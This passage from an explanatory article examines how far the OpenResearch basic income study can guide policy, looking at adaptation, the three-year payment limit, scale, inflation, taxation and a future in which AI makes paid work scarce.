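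His other reason was that cash tends to have bigger effects in poor countries, where politics is often about who gets material goods. He thinks politics shifts from economic issues to values as people get richer, and that this has already happened among Americans who are not well off by American standards. If everyone were $5,000 richer, he said, they might just complain about different things. He added that he didn't mean "complain" as a put-down, since many complaints are valid. Rhodes said even $5,000 a month might not solve chronic health problems, because solving them depends on access to the healthcare system.

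The study gives the treadmill some support, since the gain in recipients' well-being lasted only a year. Vivalt and colleagues mention the same idea, but they also cite research on lottery winners whose gains in well-being lasted. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, suggested a more ordinary explanation in *On the UBI Paper* (2024), which is that recipients' stress may have returned partly because they knew the payments would soon end.

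Even if Broockman is right about adaptation, his argument is about how people feel and what they care about in politics, and it has little bearing on work. A payment of $5,000 a month comes to $60,000 a year, and the average person in the control group reported a personal income of about $34,000. Many people could leave their jobs and still have more income than before, however quickly they got used to the money.

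Some evidence suggests that richer people reduce their earnings more for each extra dollar they receive. In the OpenResearch study, the fall in earnings seemed larger among participants who started above the poverty line. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) cites research on American lottery winners, who earned 52 cents less for every extra dollar of unearned income, compared with about 28 cents for households in the study. Hayes may therefore be right that a much larger payment would have dramatic effects, but they could well appear in employment before they appeared in health or happiness.

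### How long

Broockman appears to have made no public comment on how the three-year limit affects the results. The researchers wrote in their plan that three years is "obviously not the same as a perceived long-term guarantee" and that people may behave differently when they know the money will stop. The plan is unsigned, but Broockman very probably contributed to it, since he co-wrote a companion document, *Design for "The causal effects of basic income"*, with Rhodes, Bartik and two others.

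A simple calculation, which does not come from the study, shows why the three-year limit could matter. At 5% interest, 36 monthly payments of $1,000 are worth about $33,000 today. Someone with that sum in the bank could withdraw $1,000 a month for three years before it ran out. Permanent payments of $1,000 a month are worth $240,000, about seven times as much, because that sum would earn $12,000 in interest every year.

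If she plans ahead, she will treat the two very differently. Spread over the rest of her life, $33,000 comes to about $140 a month, which gives her little reason to change jobs. With a permanent $1,000 a month, she could go part-time for good, retire earlier or take a lower-paid job she likes better. On this reasoning, the study could greatly understate how much a UBI would reduce work.

But recipients did not plan like this. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that, under standard economic theory, they would have saved about 90% of the money and spent only about $95 a month more than the control group. Instead, they appear to have used nearly all of it as it came, either by spending more or by earning less. They built up at most about $2,000 in extra assets, and their debts rose by $1,000 to $2,000. If people on low incomes treat a monthly payment as money for that month, $1,000 a month for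 life might affect their work about as much as $1,000 a month for three years did. The seven-to-one ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much more they would cut back on work.

But some decisions depend on the end date even for people who save nothing. Quitting a job is riskier if the money will run out and you then have to explain a gap in your work history. Mowshowitz points out that a person could fall back completely on $1,000 a month for life, which he sees as both the attraction of a UBI and much of its danger. A commenter on his post replied that three years of money has its own uses, such as recovering from an abusive job or starting a planned business. A temporary payment might therefore prompt some breaks from work that a permanent one would not, because people with a permanent income could take them at any time.

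A permanent income might also do more good. Jack Landry of the Jain Family Institute, a research organisation that supports guaranteed income, argues this in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (2024). He cites a review of research on family income and children. All the studies in the review that found income to be important were of regular payments that parents could expect to last for years, while many of those that found little effect were of temporary payments or unexpected lump sums. If adults respond in the same way, the weak results on health and education may be partly due to the payments lasting only three years.

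The best evidence on duration comes from payments with no planned end. Corinth and Mayhew report that one study of Alaska's dividend found no effect on work and another found that people worked somewhat less. Members of the Eastern Cherokee tribe get a share of casino profits, and researchers found no change in whether parents worked. These cases count against the idea that people stop working as soon as an income is permanent. But the amounts were far smaller than $12,000 a year. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019, and the casino money was about $4,000 per adult.

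### How many people, and who bears the cost

Broockman mentioned scale only once, in his answer on the $5,000 question, when he imagined giving everyone the money "without affecting inflation". He was setting prices aside to make a different point. The remark suggests he knows that a universal payment might raise prices, but it doesn't show how much he thinks they would rise.

The researchers acknowledged this limitation in their plan. They spread 1,000 recipients across two states, too few in any one place to affect local wages or prices. Paying everyone in an area would probably have cost billions of dollars. Recipients also gave some of their money to friends and relatives, who would have received their own payments under a UBI. The study may therefore understate what recipients would gain if everyone around them were paid too, a problem the plan also raises. Nor could the study show whether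 attitudes to work would change in a community where everyone had an income without a job.

John Arnold, a philanthropist whose foundation has refused to fund such pilots, says they test a "Lucky Few Basic Income". For example, a recipient in Chicago could use her $1,000 to outbid other tenants for a better flat. But if every tenant in the city had an extra $1,000 and the number of flats stayed the same, much of the money could go to landlords. Prices would probably rise much less for goods that producers can easily make more of, such as clothes.

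Much also depends on how the government pays for the programme. Landry accepts that a UBI without tax rises or spending cuts would be inflationary. But he adds that if many people worked less, employers would probably have to raise wages to attract staff, which would help the low-paid.

These problems are much smaller for a modest programme. Paying $12,000 a year to roughly 260 million American adults would cost more than $3 trillion a year. Landry gives the cost of the expanded Child Tax Credit, a payment to families with children, as about $100 billion. He cites an estimate by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation that the credit's wider effects on the economy would add less than 10% to that cost. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to a limited programme for people on low incomes, but a much poorer guide to a payment for every adult.

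Taxes would change people's incentives as well as their incomes. Suppose, for illustration, that a new 25% tax on earnings paid for a UBI of $12,000. Someone earning $48,000 would pay $12,000 in extra tax and break even, but she would keep 25 cents less of every additional dollar she earned. The study's recipients faced no such tax, so they worked less only because they had more money. Under a UBI, many people would have no more money than before and less reason to work extra hours.

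The study also leaves out most of the people a UBI would cover, because it enrolled nobody over 40 and nobody with a high income. If better-off people do respond more strongly to unearned income, those who gained from a UBI might cut back on work more than the study's recipients did. But many better-off people would lose more in tax than they received, which would give them a reason to work more, while the higher tax rate would give them a reason to work less. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

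Paying only the poor might discourage work as much as paying everyone, or more. Vivalt and colleagues point out that almost all large American cash programmes reduce payments as people earn more, which gives recipients an extra reason to work less. The study's payments did not fall as earnings rose, so a permanent programme whose payments did could reduce work by more than the study found.

The effects of a UBI would also depend on whether it added to existing benefits or replaced them. The study only added cash to what people already had. Mowshowitz describes a proposal by the economist Arnold Kling to replace current benefits with a small universal payment, perhaps $5,000 a year for a family of four. Kling expects this to encourage work, because people would no longer lose benefits as they earned more. But people in subsidised housing or on disability benefits could lose a lot from such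 a swap, and the study excluded them.

Iran has tried something close to a universal payment. In 2011, it began giving more than 70 million people cash equal to 28% of the median income per person. The researchers' plan cites a study that found no effect on whether people worked, though they caution that Iran's circumstances are very different from America's. The payments also replaced subsidies that had kept energy cheap, so the cash partly made up for higher prices.

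Even the effect of the cash on its recipients might have been different at another time. Corinth and Mayhew rank the OpenResearch study among the best American pilots, but they warn that all the pilots they examined took place at least partly during the pandemic or its aftermath. When the payments began, the federal government was about to send most Americans two more rounds of stimulus cheques, and high inflation followed. They advise caution about applying any of the results to a permanent, nationwide programme.

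### If AI makes paid work scarce

Altman offered to fund the research because he expected technology to eliminate jobs. Broockman appears not to have said publicly whether the results would apply if that happened.

Mowshowitz thinks we can learn little from the results about a permanent, universal income. When people work less today, the economy loses what they would have produced, which he counts as a real cost of giving them money. If machines could do the same jobs better and more cheaply, that cost would largely disappear, and the fall in employment would no longer be much of an argument against a UBI. Landry similarly observes that people who see a UBI as preparation for a future without work may not care whether recipients work slightly less now.

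Recipients' circumstances would also be different. In the study, the payments topped up other income, and people who left a job could look for another. For someone whose occupation had disappeared, $1,000 a month might be their only income. The government would also have to fund the payments from something other than taxes on wages, probably taxes on the profits of the companies that had replaced the workers.

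The findings on education and job quality are more relevant to the years before that point, when only some jobs have disappeared. Recipients did not study significantly more or find better jobs, so cash alone may not be enough to move displaced workers into new occupations. This evidence is indirect, because most recipients' occupations had not just disappeared, so they had less reason to retrain.

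If Broockman's argument about traceability is right, the study's political results would apply least to a permanent, universal income. The study's recipients could not vote on how much they got. People who lived mainly on a government payment would know where it came from and would have a strong reason to vote for whoever promised to raise it.
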